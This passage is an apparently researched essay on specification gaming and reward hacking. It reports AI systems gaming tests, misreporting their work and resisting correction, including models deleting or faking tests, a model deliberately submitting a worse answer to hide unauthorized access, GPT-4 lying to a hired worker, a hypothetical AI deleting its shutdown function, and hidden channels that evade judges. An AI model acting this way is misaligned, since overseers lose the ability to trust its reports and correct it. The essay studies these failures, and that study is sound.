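Turner accepts that some designs give an AI a strong incentive to exploit loopholes, and concludes that nobody should build them. In these designs, an "actor" proposes plans, a "grader" scores them, and the actor aims only for a high score. Turner gives the example of a mother whose child is goofing off at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing things she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgment, he gains by fooling her. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. The schemes Turner would abandon include making an AI aim for a favorable verdict from an honest reporter like the SmartVault's.

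In Turner's account, a child who cares about working hard is different because his values guide his search rather than serve as its target. Someone who values candy has thousands of small dispositions to seek it out, and losing one, such as salivating at the word "candy" when hungry, would not stop them from valuing it. Such values need not be correct in every imaginable situation. An AI that wants diamonds might in principle come across a plan misleading enough to fool its own judgment. A grade-seeker has a reason to look for such plans, but the AI that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid them, because it can foresee that being fooled yields few diamonds.

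Shah's main reply was that someone still has to instill the values. The mother might end up with a child who values hard challenges, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. The trainers of a diamond-seeking AI might mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward it for making pictures. Or they might reinforce a liking for pretty, transparent rocks, and the AI would later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner had argued that an AI can lose pieces of a value without disaster, but Shah worried that training could instill the wrong value to begin with.

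The two positions differ on whose standard defines a mistake. Turner's diamond-seeker guards against what would be mistakes by its own values. An AI that values clear quartz is not making a mistake by its own standard when it produces quartz, so it has no reason to avoid producing it. Turner's argument therefore rules out the incentive to exploit a grader, but not the risk that training rewarded the wrong thing. Experimenters have only begun to test which kind of motive trained models acquire.

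Yudkowsky's own advice is close to Turner's. In the dialogue, a careful programmer encrypts the password file and hides the key elsewhere, so an attacker has to steal two things. Someone with a security mindset stores only a scrambled form of each password that can't feasibly be reversed, so reading the file doesn't help the attacker. The equivalent for AI is never to run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* summarizes this approach to powerful adversarial optimizers as "just don't do it, ever, in any context". Pope acknowledges that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating hostile intelligences but considers this much harder than Pope does.

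### Realism

Christiano's failure stories feature neural networks that simulate physics at a low level or make logical deductions from a list of axioms. Christiano grants that networks do not learn such things in practice, which makes many people doubt the stories, but replies that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble deduction or physical modeling, among many other things. As with the tidy predictor in the SmartVault, Christiano had seen no safety method that works only if the model is messy. People are more likely to understand some part of a bigger, messier model, but less likely to understand every part.

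A real network may still lack the feature that a counterexample depends on. Pope expects real systems to vary much less than the counterexamples suggest. Researchers have trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network with nearly 30 million. Most training data also comes from human text. But similar networks can still share a weakness.

The pseudonymous writer lc proposed a stricter standard, borrowed from the hacker slogan "POC || GTFO", which roughly means "show a proof of concept or get out". Someone who finds a flaw gets credit only for demonstrating it, at least in a toy program, however convincing their argument is. According to lc, newcomers to security are often shocked by how many of their attacks "almost" work. The attacks fail because defenders anticipated them and chose technical details that the newcomers don't know about. The industry also rewards alarm,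 since people forget a false warning within a few years but remember a missed attack.

In lc's example, a party guest who has heard of one kind of memory attack warns the programmer who wrote fingerd, a 1980s network program. The guest is right that the program has a loophole but wrong about what it is, and describes an attack that would normally be impossible. The two settle on a defense against that attack, and years later most of the internet goes down. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies.

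Readers of lc's essay replied that the standard suits some claims better than others. If a critic names a particular flaw, the developer can fairly ask for a demonstration. If the developer claims to be 99.99999% sure that there is no serious flaw, the critic can point to the long record of flawed software whose makers thought the same. Someone else objected that AI has no such record yet. But cryptographers held a conference on resisting quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was a machine that had factored 15.

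Small demonstrations can mislead in both directions. One commenter described a toy simulation in which a harmful optimizer emerged inside a training process, and a more realistic version in which it faded away. Shah considered the existing demonstrations of AI systems learning the wrong goal to be weak evidence about deception, because most of their designers had set out to produce the failure, more varied training data would have fixed it, and the systems' good behavior in training was not a means to another goal. If an AI behaves well until it is too strong to stop, a full demonstration would require the disaster to happen. One reader welcomed lc's emphasis on demonstrations but did not want one of that kind.

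### One counterexample, premise by premise

In one of Christiano's stories, an AI designs a computing cluster. Like the AI in the SmartVault, it carries out whatever series of actions it expects people to rate highest. One such series creates security holes that people do not understand, brings in an outside attacker through an innocent-looking email, and corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

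It is easy to accept that the loophole exists, because an intruder who controls a benchmark can make it report any number. It is less certain than it seems that a stronger system would find it. Christiano described a kind of plan without giving the actual security holes or the email, so the AI would have to find a version that works. An AI much better than people at computer security probably could, but one that can choose only how to arrange the hardware could not.

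The design itself gives the AI an incentive to fake results, because the AI takes whichever action it expects to be rated highest, and a faked result can be rated higher than any real one. An agent that had learned to care about fast clusters would have a reason to fake a benchmark only if training had mistakenly rewarded something similar, since faking a benchmark doesn't make any cluster faster.

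This kind of failure is realistic only if somebody builds an AI that searches widely over actions, understands their effects far better than the people rating them, and chooses among them solely by those ratings. Christiano thought such a failure was "pretty likely eventually", but far from certain and perhaps a long way off.

Even if existence and coverage are each at 90%, the product of all four probabilities can vary widely. It is 73% if incentive and realism are each at 95%, and 3% if each is at 20%. The result depends mostly on realism for the AI that plans by ratings, and mostly on incentive for the agent that learned its values.

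### A failed guarantee

One real loophole refutes a guarantee of safety, even if no system would ever use it. A loophole that works only under unconfirmed conditions refutes the claim that the proposal is safe whether or not those conditions hold. Neither result shows how likely a system is to exploit a loophole.

Designers can sometimes act without knowing that probability. Yudkowsky once discussed measuring how fast an AI was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought such rapid progress unlikely, but Yudkowsky answered that a designer should not have to guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it. If that precaution has few drawbacks, designers have little need to settle how fast the AI will improve.

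Other precautions take too much work to apply to every suspected flaw. In an online debate about applying security thinking to AI, a former web developer recalled many potential bugs that had a decent chance of making the team's software vulnerable. The team didn't have time to fix them all, but that was no reason to believe the bugs weren't there. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues ask when it is worth delegating decisions to an imperfectly aligned AI under uncertainty. For a proposal with a known loophole, the answer depends on how likely the system is to use the loophole and how much harm that would do, and we can't estimate either from the counterexample alone.

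## What trained systems have exploited

A counterexample on paper does not show how often a system would use a loophole. Trained systems offer some evidence, because many have scored well in ways their designers did not intend. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking* when the objective is a training reward. The cases they have collected over the years can show whether trained systems find the loopholes that people foresaw, and whether they find others.

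### The collections

In 2018, the AI researcher Joel Lehman and colleagues compiled an early collection of stories from digital evolution, in which a computer repeatedly keeps the best of many candidate designs and varies them. In one story, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that walked quickly, so he selected them for the horizontal speed of their center of mass. He got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over.

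Another case resembles Arbital's fable of an AI that behaves well until nobody can stop it. In 2001, Wilke and colleagues were studying self-copying programs and wanted to block any mutation that made them copy faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test environment's inputs and stop copying when they received them. Unlike the AI in the fable, which predicts what its programmers will do, these programs evolved this behavior without any awareness of being tested.

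Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list of similar cases from across machine learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which she and Lehman later co-wrote, collects 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the other ten come from papers, interviews and posts. The team sent a call through their networks and social media, and wrote to researchers who had told them a good story before. They asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe".

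The collection of 26 anecdotes mostly leaves out staged tests, in which experimenters set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. One exception is GPT-4's use of a hired worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment. It came up with the lie itself, but researchers had suggested hiring someone and passed the messages along by hand. Some of the anecdotes are not exploits, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which broke the conventions of human play and helped to win the game.

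### Four exploits and their precedents

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximize the score, assuming that this would mean finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. According to Dharna and colleagues' retelling of a 2016 post, the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% higher than human players.

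The economist Charles Goodhart first described this kind of failure in 1975. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. But the law is too general to predict that the boat would circle in a lagoon. Dharna and colleagues doubt that it would have circled forever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently. Someone who read only the scoring rule could have suspected a loophole, but would have needed the map to find it.

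In 2017 a team including Paul Christiano, who later helped write the SmartVault report, trained a robot claw to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips, all shown from a single angle, and picked the clip in each pair that looked closer to success. The claw learned from their choices. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

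The claw's exploit closely resembles the vault example, where a plan succeeds if the camera shows a diamond. But the claw came four years earlier, so the vault was not a prediction of it. Yudkowsky's molecular smiles are the better precedent, because they also satisfy a judge by appearance alone. The exploit took less skill than a reader would expect from either story. The agent began by moving at random and did not need to understand cameras or people.

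The claw is good evidence that a search for human approval will find options that merely look good. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the SmartVault problem. Depth cues were enough to expose the claw, but the vault's designers worried about tampering that no extra sensor would reveal. They also assumed that the AI knew the diamond was gone and might not tell them, but the claw experiment didn't test whether a system would report what it knew.

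CycleGAN is a method for training a pair of image translators, not an agent. Casey Chu and colleagues (2017) used it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. The translators were trained to make maps that looked real and to reconstruct the original photographs from them. These goals conflict because a map leaves out most of the detail in a photograph. The system met both by hiding the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed plain gray there, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction.

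In the 2022 ELK contest, ARC objected to some entries on the grounds that a dishonest reporter could pass information to a second AI in code. An ordinary image translator had already done something similar five years earlier, so the counterexample is less contrived than it may sound. The translator developed its hidden channel because the channel lowered its error, not because of any intent to conceal.

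Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a reward for curiosity. The program stored shrunken images of the screen and rewarded the agent whenever a new screen differed enough from all of them. This got the agent out of its starting room, but it then stopped in a part of the first town where rippling water, animated flowers and people walking about endlessly produced new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went off to explore.

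Researchers already called this the "noisy TV" problem, after a curious agent that gets stuck watching unpredictable noise. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Schmidhuber in 2009, that a machine could collect a reward for discovery without discovering anything useful. He imagined the machine building an encryption device, whereas the Pokémon agent only had to look at flowers. A forecaster who expected the device would have correctly identified the weakness in the reward but not how the agent would exploit it.

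The case is also evidence against relying on foresight to prevent such failures. The noisy-TV problem was already in the literature, but the loophole still got into the reward. To apply that knowledge, a designer has to recognize that the flowers in this particular game are an example of the problem.

### What nobody had thought of

Other exploits relied on facts that the designers had not considered. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit that would oscillate steadily at 25 kHz without the capacitors that engineers would normally use. One circuit earned a near-perfect score but did not oscillate stably. It worked as a radio, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period to earn the high score. A designer who reviewed only the circuit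 diagram would have had no reason to think about the other machines in the room.

A case from the dungeon game *NetHack* bears directly on search strength. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model's judgments of progress to reward an agent for exploring, then set it the task of reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent succeeded 40% of the time. When the researchers looked at its games, they found that it stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and ate it, which causes hallucinations. Every monster on the screen then kept changing its appearance at random, and sooner or later one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, which the program that checked for success counted as reaching the real one.

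Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this loophole. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their algorithm explored more effectively and so reached rarer parts of the game. If they were right, the earlier algorithms missed the loophole only because they were too weak at exploring, and nobody could have learned this from those algorithms' results.

Different kinds of systems also arrive at similar exploits. An evolutionary algorithm produced a gait that let a six-legged robot move quickly upside down without using its feet. Years later, Batra and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to look for varied ways for a simulated humanoid to walk. They assumed that it could not move forward with its feet off the ground, and they removed a rule that ended a trial whenever it fell. The humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips. Since evolution and reinforcement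 learning reached much the same trick, a loophole that one optimizer has used is a reasonable guide to what another might find, at least in similar settings.

Several exploits involved learned judges, which Alex Turner doubted anyone could make robust against a capable actor. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game *Doom*. The agent learned to move in a way that kept the imitation monsters from ever launching a fireball, which would not work in the real game. In Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search looked for prompts that made a language model respond unsafely, as scored by a classifier. The search found prompts that made the classifier label safe responses as unsafe. A judge that compared responses with each other gave better results, so some judges are harder to fool than others. But these searches fooled their judges despite being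 far less intelligent than the actors Turner had in mind.

In one case, an agent with more training did not use a loophole that a less trained agent exploited. In the game *Minecraft*, the less trained agent learned to make an item appear in its inventory by clicking on the item's recipe and closing the window early. The reward program counted the item as obtained, although the agent could not use it. Baker and colleagues (2022) saw this in an agent that had first learned from a broad set of videos of human players, but not in one that had then studied the opening minutes of the game, when people make their basic tools properly. A working tool leads to better materials and more reward, but an unusable one does not. Dharna and colleagues interpret this to mean that an agent that has learned to reach the later rewards will abandon the trick even if it rediscovers it. A more capable system is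 therefore more likely to find a loophole but may have less reason to use it, depending on how much reward it can get by playing properly.

### Why the collections give no rates

Dharna and colleagues conclude that inventive and even mischievous behavior is normal in AI agents. Their collection cannot establish this. Suppose that N training runs contain a usable loophole, that a fraction u of them exploit it, that researchers notice a fraction d of the exploits, and that a fraction r of those reach the collection. Then

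number of entries = N × u × d × r.

The collection doesn't show how common exploits are, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing odd happened. If, for example, 20 entries were exploits, researchers noticed half of all exploits, and one in a hundred of those they noticed got into the collection, there would have been 4,000 exploits. Those could have come from 8,000 runs, which would make exploits very common, or from 8 million, which would make them rare.

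Contributors were also asked for surprising stories, which skews any comparison between foreseen and unforeseen loopholes. A designer who foresees a loophole and closes it before training has no story to submit, and few people will bother to submit one about a system using a loophole that everybody expected. The collections therefore probably make human foresight look worse than it is.

Reported cases also leave out the exploits that nobody noticed, and exploits can be easy to miss. CycleGAN's maps looked fine, and some StarCraft agents earned rising rewards, as their trainers hoped, while the game's built-in AI did the fighting. A capable model may even hide what it has done. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, the document that describes the model's testing. The model gained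 unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If stronger systems get better at hiding exploits, the number of reported cases could fall while actual exploits increase.

Even so, a single well-documented case shows that trained systems can do this. To learn how often they do it, researchers have to decide in advance which runs to count.

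### Measured rates

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes tasks in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended. The tasks cover eight settings, five of which do not involve coding. Every model tested exploited the loopholes at a non-negligible rate in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least. Mitigations applied when the model is in use reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

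Because the researchers put the loopholes there, they know how many chances each model had and can recognize an exploit when they see one. It also means that their rates cover only loopholes people already know about. They chose tasks on which gaming is rewarded, so a rate from this suite doesn't estimate how often a model cheats in ordinary work. Anecdotes can reveal loopholes nobody imagined, but they don't show how often models exploit them.

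The suite gives better evidence about what causes exploitation. In 2022 Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had reported cases in which agents abruptly began to exploit flawed rewards once they passed some level of capability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate of exploitation, while letting a model reason for longer increased it only slightly. If the exploits depended mainly on having time to search, longer reasoning should have made more difference. The gap between Grok 4 and the Claude models also suggests that exploitation depends on how developers train a model as well as on how capable it is.

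Several transcripts in *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI agents, show models turning to loopholes after honest attempts fail. GPT-5.2 spent 15 turns struggling to configure a server and then deleted the script meant to test it. On another task it could not compile the database program SQLite, so it wrote its own test file and passed that. GPT-5 mini, which also had trouble compiling SQLite, read the tests and then created a fake program that gave the expected replies, along with dummy files to satisfy the other checks. Models from companies other than OpenAI also gamed the tests, but much less often.

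These models did not need to search hard for the loophole, since they could read the test file. It is unclear whether they would have used it if they had managed to compile SQLite. A stronger model might complete the same task honestly and cheat on a harder one, and its measured cheating rate would then depend on both task difficulty and its inclination to cheat.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such behavior as routine in current systems, which write expected answers into their code, train on test data and play down problems in their work. It also calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", which is a reason to be cautious about inferring motives from the rates. A model that deletes a test may be aiming for a high score, or it may have learned a habit that happened to earn one.

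### Whether training produces reward-seekers

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which is unintended behavior that scores well, from *reward-seeking*, which is reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. The CoastRunners boat was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, since it had no concept of a reward. Reward-seeking can also occur without hacking, as when a coding model considers faking its test results but does the work properly because it expects a grader to catch the fake. Its good behavior then depends on that expectation.

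The distinction matters for the premise about incentive because a reward-seeker has a reason to use any loophole it finds, including ones that never came up in training, while a model with a few bad habits will repeat them in familiar settings. But the two can be hard to tell apart, and a reward-seeker also looks just like an honest model wherever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Let b₁ be the rate of broken promises in the copy that believes the grader rewards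 completion, and b₂ the rate in the copy that believes it rewards honesty. The difference

b₁ − b₂

measures how far the model sides with the grader. For a model that sided with its developers it would be negative, because the documents always give them the opposite preference.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning, which included no safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other. For the later version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The model acquired these beliefs from training on documents, not from instructions in its prompt.

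To test whether later versions are just more easily swayed by documents of any kind, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless matters of coding style, such as a preference for double quotes, in 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, the models sided more and more with the grader against other authorities, though the size of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two authorities against each other and neither was a grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little, so general suggestibility is a poor explanation for the trend.

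gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted toward the grader by an average of 33 points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86. Learning to cheat may therefore encourage a model to seek reward in other settings.

These results are limited evidence about released models, because the o3 versions had no safety training and the experimenters created the conflict between grader and developers. The test can also miss reward-seekers. In some transcripts the model recognized the setup as a test and sided with users, reasoning that graders would reward this.

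In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3 and did not see the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't always, and one replication on a different model cannot show which difference between the two models mattered.

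Other researchers are trying to work out when to expect it. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, suppose that each kind of attempt i has a share pᵢ of all attempts, and that training multiplies this share by a weight wᵢ and then rescales the shares to add up to one. If s is 1 for attempts that show a trait and 0 for the rest, the trait's share changes by

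Cov(w, s) / (average w),

where Cov(w, s) is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get higher weights.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts. Those attempts get an average weight of 0.6 and the others 0.4. The covariance between thinking about the grader and weight is 0.05 and the average weight is 0.5, so the share of attempts with such thinking rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%, in one step. It rises because thinking about the grader is correlated with success, even though nobody rewarded the thinking itself. If it made no difference to success, the covariance would be zero and the share would not change. A trait that never appears in any attempt also has zero covariance, so its share stays at zero however well it would have scored.

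*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the idea first on a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, then on small language models. In the toy model, the reward depended on a hidden quality of the action. The actions also had a trait that was correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

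By this reasoning, reward-seeking should spread where thinking about the grader raises scores. *Physics of RL* uses another toy model to argue that varied training makes this more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, whereas a habit that works in one may be useless in the next. In the toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still end up dominant if training was varied enough. This might explain why o3 and Olmo differ, but testing that would require changing only the variety of training.

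Developers can also use training to encourage better behavior. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes mixing a small amount of data about beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a model's reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on dozens of evaluations, including some for reward hacking and deception. It could have learned to care about people, or it could have learned that graders like to see such concern. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish these explanations by giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader wants.

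## Whether closing known loopholes makes a proposal safe

When researchers catch a system exploiting a loophole, they usually close it and train the system again. A *patch* is a change that blocks one known loophole and leaves the rest of the proposal as it was. The depth cues that exposed the robot claw were a patch, and so was the higher novelty threshold that got the *Pokémon Red* agent away from the flowers. If patches generally worked, each loophole people found would leave one fewer for a stronger system to exploit, and a long list of patches would be a reason for confidence.

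### The next best option

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this may fail. An optimizer that can no longer use its best option takes the next best, which is often very similar because it scores highly for the same reason. In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and takes out the garbage until it becomes capable enough to think of heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points from any event in which the AI gives people heroin. With some invented figures, its options might look like this:

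| Option | Score | True value | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Give people cocaine | 97 | −95 | 97 |
| Invent a new happiness drug | 95 | −90 | 95 |
| Tell jokes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Take out the garbage | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The AI switches from heroin to cocaine, which is almost as bad. The programmers need a penalty for every harmful option that scores above the best harmless one. This table has three such options, but in the story the AI keeps thinking of more. It plans to build a separate machine that gives people heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. The programmers block each plan, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. Once the AI is too capable for anyone to edit it against its will, it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

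The *Pokémon* patch worked because the other high-scoring options were harmless. Suppose watching the flowers scored 100 and was worth nothing, while exploring the next town scored 60 and was worth 60. Once the higher threshold cut the score for the flowers to zero, exploring scored highest, so one patch was enough. Whether a patch works therefore depends on what else scores highly, which a designer can't learn by looking only at the blocked option.

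According to Arbital, the problem is likely to recur when the system's search can turn up substitutes, the domain is rich, and the designers can't specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, so if a program is penalized for playing in the center, people can check every other square and see that none is a substitute. Chess is too large for people to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't have to keep patching its criteria for good play. A bad enough chess program could still show the pattern. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, forbidding that might lead it to move the queen to the left edge.

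A commenter on the page agreed with the argument but doubted that it would matter much. The commenter thought nobody sensible would build an advanced AI to maximize something and then subtract penalties for bad solutions, because that approach "looks totally doomed". Someone replied that advanced systems will probably end up maximizing something over a rich space anyway. Current practice gives this reply some support, since reinforcement learning researchers do adjust the reward or the environment when an agent games it. The commenter may still be right about the designs people would trust with more power.

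### Patch resistance

Some problems seem especially likely to come back. Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a difficulty as *patch-resistant* if the speaker thinks most simple solutions will fail to resolve it and will regenerate it somewhere else. Such a difficulty may still be solvable.

A loophole can be hard to patch when it serves a strategy that helps with almost any goal, such as staying switched on. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function and the AI deletes it, because it can achieve more if nobody shuts it down. The programmers add a large penalty for deleting or blocking the function, so the AI writes another function that restarts the AI after a shutdown. They then penalize running after a shutdown, so the AI builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is off.

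The other source of loopholes is a goal too complicated to describe simply. The programmers of the smile-seeking AI can tell it to produce the brain states that normally cause smiles, then rule out artificial drugs and genetic changes, then insist on events that naturally make people happy. It will then propose putting everyone in a simulated world. Each description leaves out something the programmers care about, so the option that best fits it is unlikely to be one they would want.

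Whether a problem counts as patch-resistant also depends on what people know how to build. An earlier version of the definition, on the forum LessWrong, made the term "relative to the current state of the art". Someone could believe that a goal system covering everything people value would prevent most nearest unblocked strategies, and still call the problem patch-resistant because nobody knows how to build such a system.

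Arbital describes how early AI programmers tried to write logical rules for reasoning about a burglar alarm. The alarm suggests a burglar, but an earthquake also sets off the alarm, so an alarm during an earthquake suggests no burglar after all. The programmers needed ever more special cases to make rules like these work together, until somebody found the right representation. A Bayes net, like the one in the SmartVault's predictor, gets all of these inferences from one compact structure.

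Arbital also predicts that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. A stronger search adds rows to the table, and some may be harmful options that outscore everything the developers have checked. The prediction follows if the three conditions hold, but it would take experiments to learn how quickly such rows appear.

### Learning from patches, or listing what is allowed

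Suppose that a cleaning robot rushes its work and breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner adds a rule each time. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested having the robot learn what the rules have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. Even a single rule takes some learning, since the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong hoped that an AI could also infer prohibitions quite unlike its examples, such as one against imprisoning small children. But the AI might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the rules, and Armstrong left open whether anyone could prevent this.

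The idea works best when the intended rule is also the simplest. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a learner biased toward simple rules will probably learn the intended one. But in the discussion, someone pointed out that the wrong rule is sometimes simpler. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "rewards come from the button" is simpler than any account of what the people were trying to encourage, and a learner that adopts it has a reason to seize the button.

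Arbital recommends what it calls *conservative categories*, where designers list the strategies and outcomes they allow and the AI stays within that list. This rules out harmful options that nobody thought of, which a list of prohibitions would leave available. But it also rules out every good option that nobody thought of, including the surprising ones that might be the main reason to build the AI. The designers still need a test for whether a plan falls within a permitted category, and that test can have loopholes too.

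### When an imperfect reward is safe to optimize

A reward can leave things out and still be safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the robot gets one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worse for the owner. If it gets a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

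To make this precise, let a *policy* be a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the designers' stand-in for the true reward J₂, moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

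The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which is roughly a policy together with every policy whose probabilities differ only slightly from it. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

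The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later occasions counting for less. Unless two reward functions effectively point in the same direction, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. An open set always includes a pair of policies that differ by such a change.

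The robot example shows why the set of policies matters. Giving the robot points for the attic and bedroom was safe when it could only clean a room or leave it alone. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with a 90% chance scores 0.9 and is worth 1.9 on average. The same reward is now hackable, because the policy with the higher score is worth less to the owner.

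Designers can't avoid the problem by considering only policies that already score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, because both sets contain open sets. If the set of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on a single line. It also proves that the same conditions don't guarantee unhackability when the agent's model of the world is imperfect, as it was for the agent that trained inside an imitation of *Doom*. For infinite sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a safe simplification exists and one where the same simplification fails, and they leave the general question open.

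Patching a reward function replaces one imperfect reward function with another. If the set of policies is open, no number of patches can make a useful reward unhackable unless the patched reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. If the set is finite, an unhackable substitute for the true reward exists, but the designers' patches are not guaranteed to produce it.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because a reward counts as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies. The two policies might differ very little in true value, or training might never come near them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also covers behavior that scores badly but would be wonderful, which they see as little cause for concern because, for example, an agent learning to wash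 dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving definition. A reward that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repair method rules this out, so optimizing a repaired reward can be guaranteed to do no worse than the reference policy, even if the repaired reward still ranks some policies wrongly.

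### Patches in games

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a separate agent controls each unit in an army. The designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. But the Protoss, a race in the game, regenerate their shields, so agents learned to let these enemies recover and then damage them again instead of killing them. According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers patched this, and the agents then broke the simulator by running out of the area in which they had control, so the game's built-in AI fought for them. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

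The escape may not have been a response to the shield patch, because Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, places it in "the first experiments" without the extra rewards for damage. It also relied on a flaw in the same environment that was unrelated to shield farming, so blocking either exploit would not have prevented the other.

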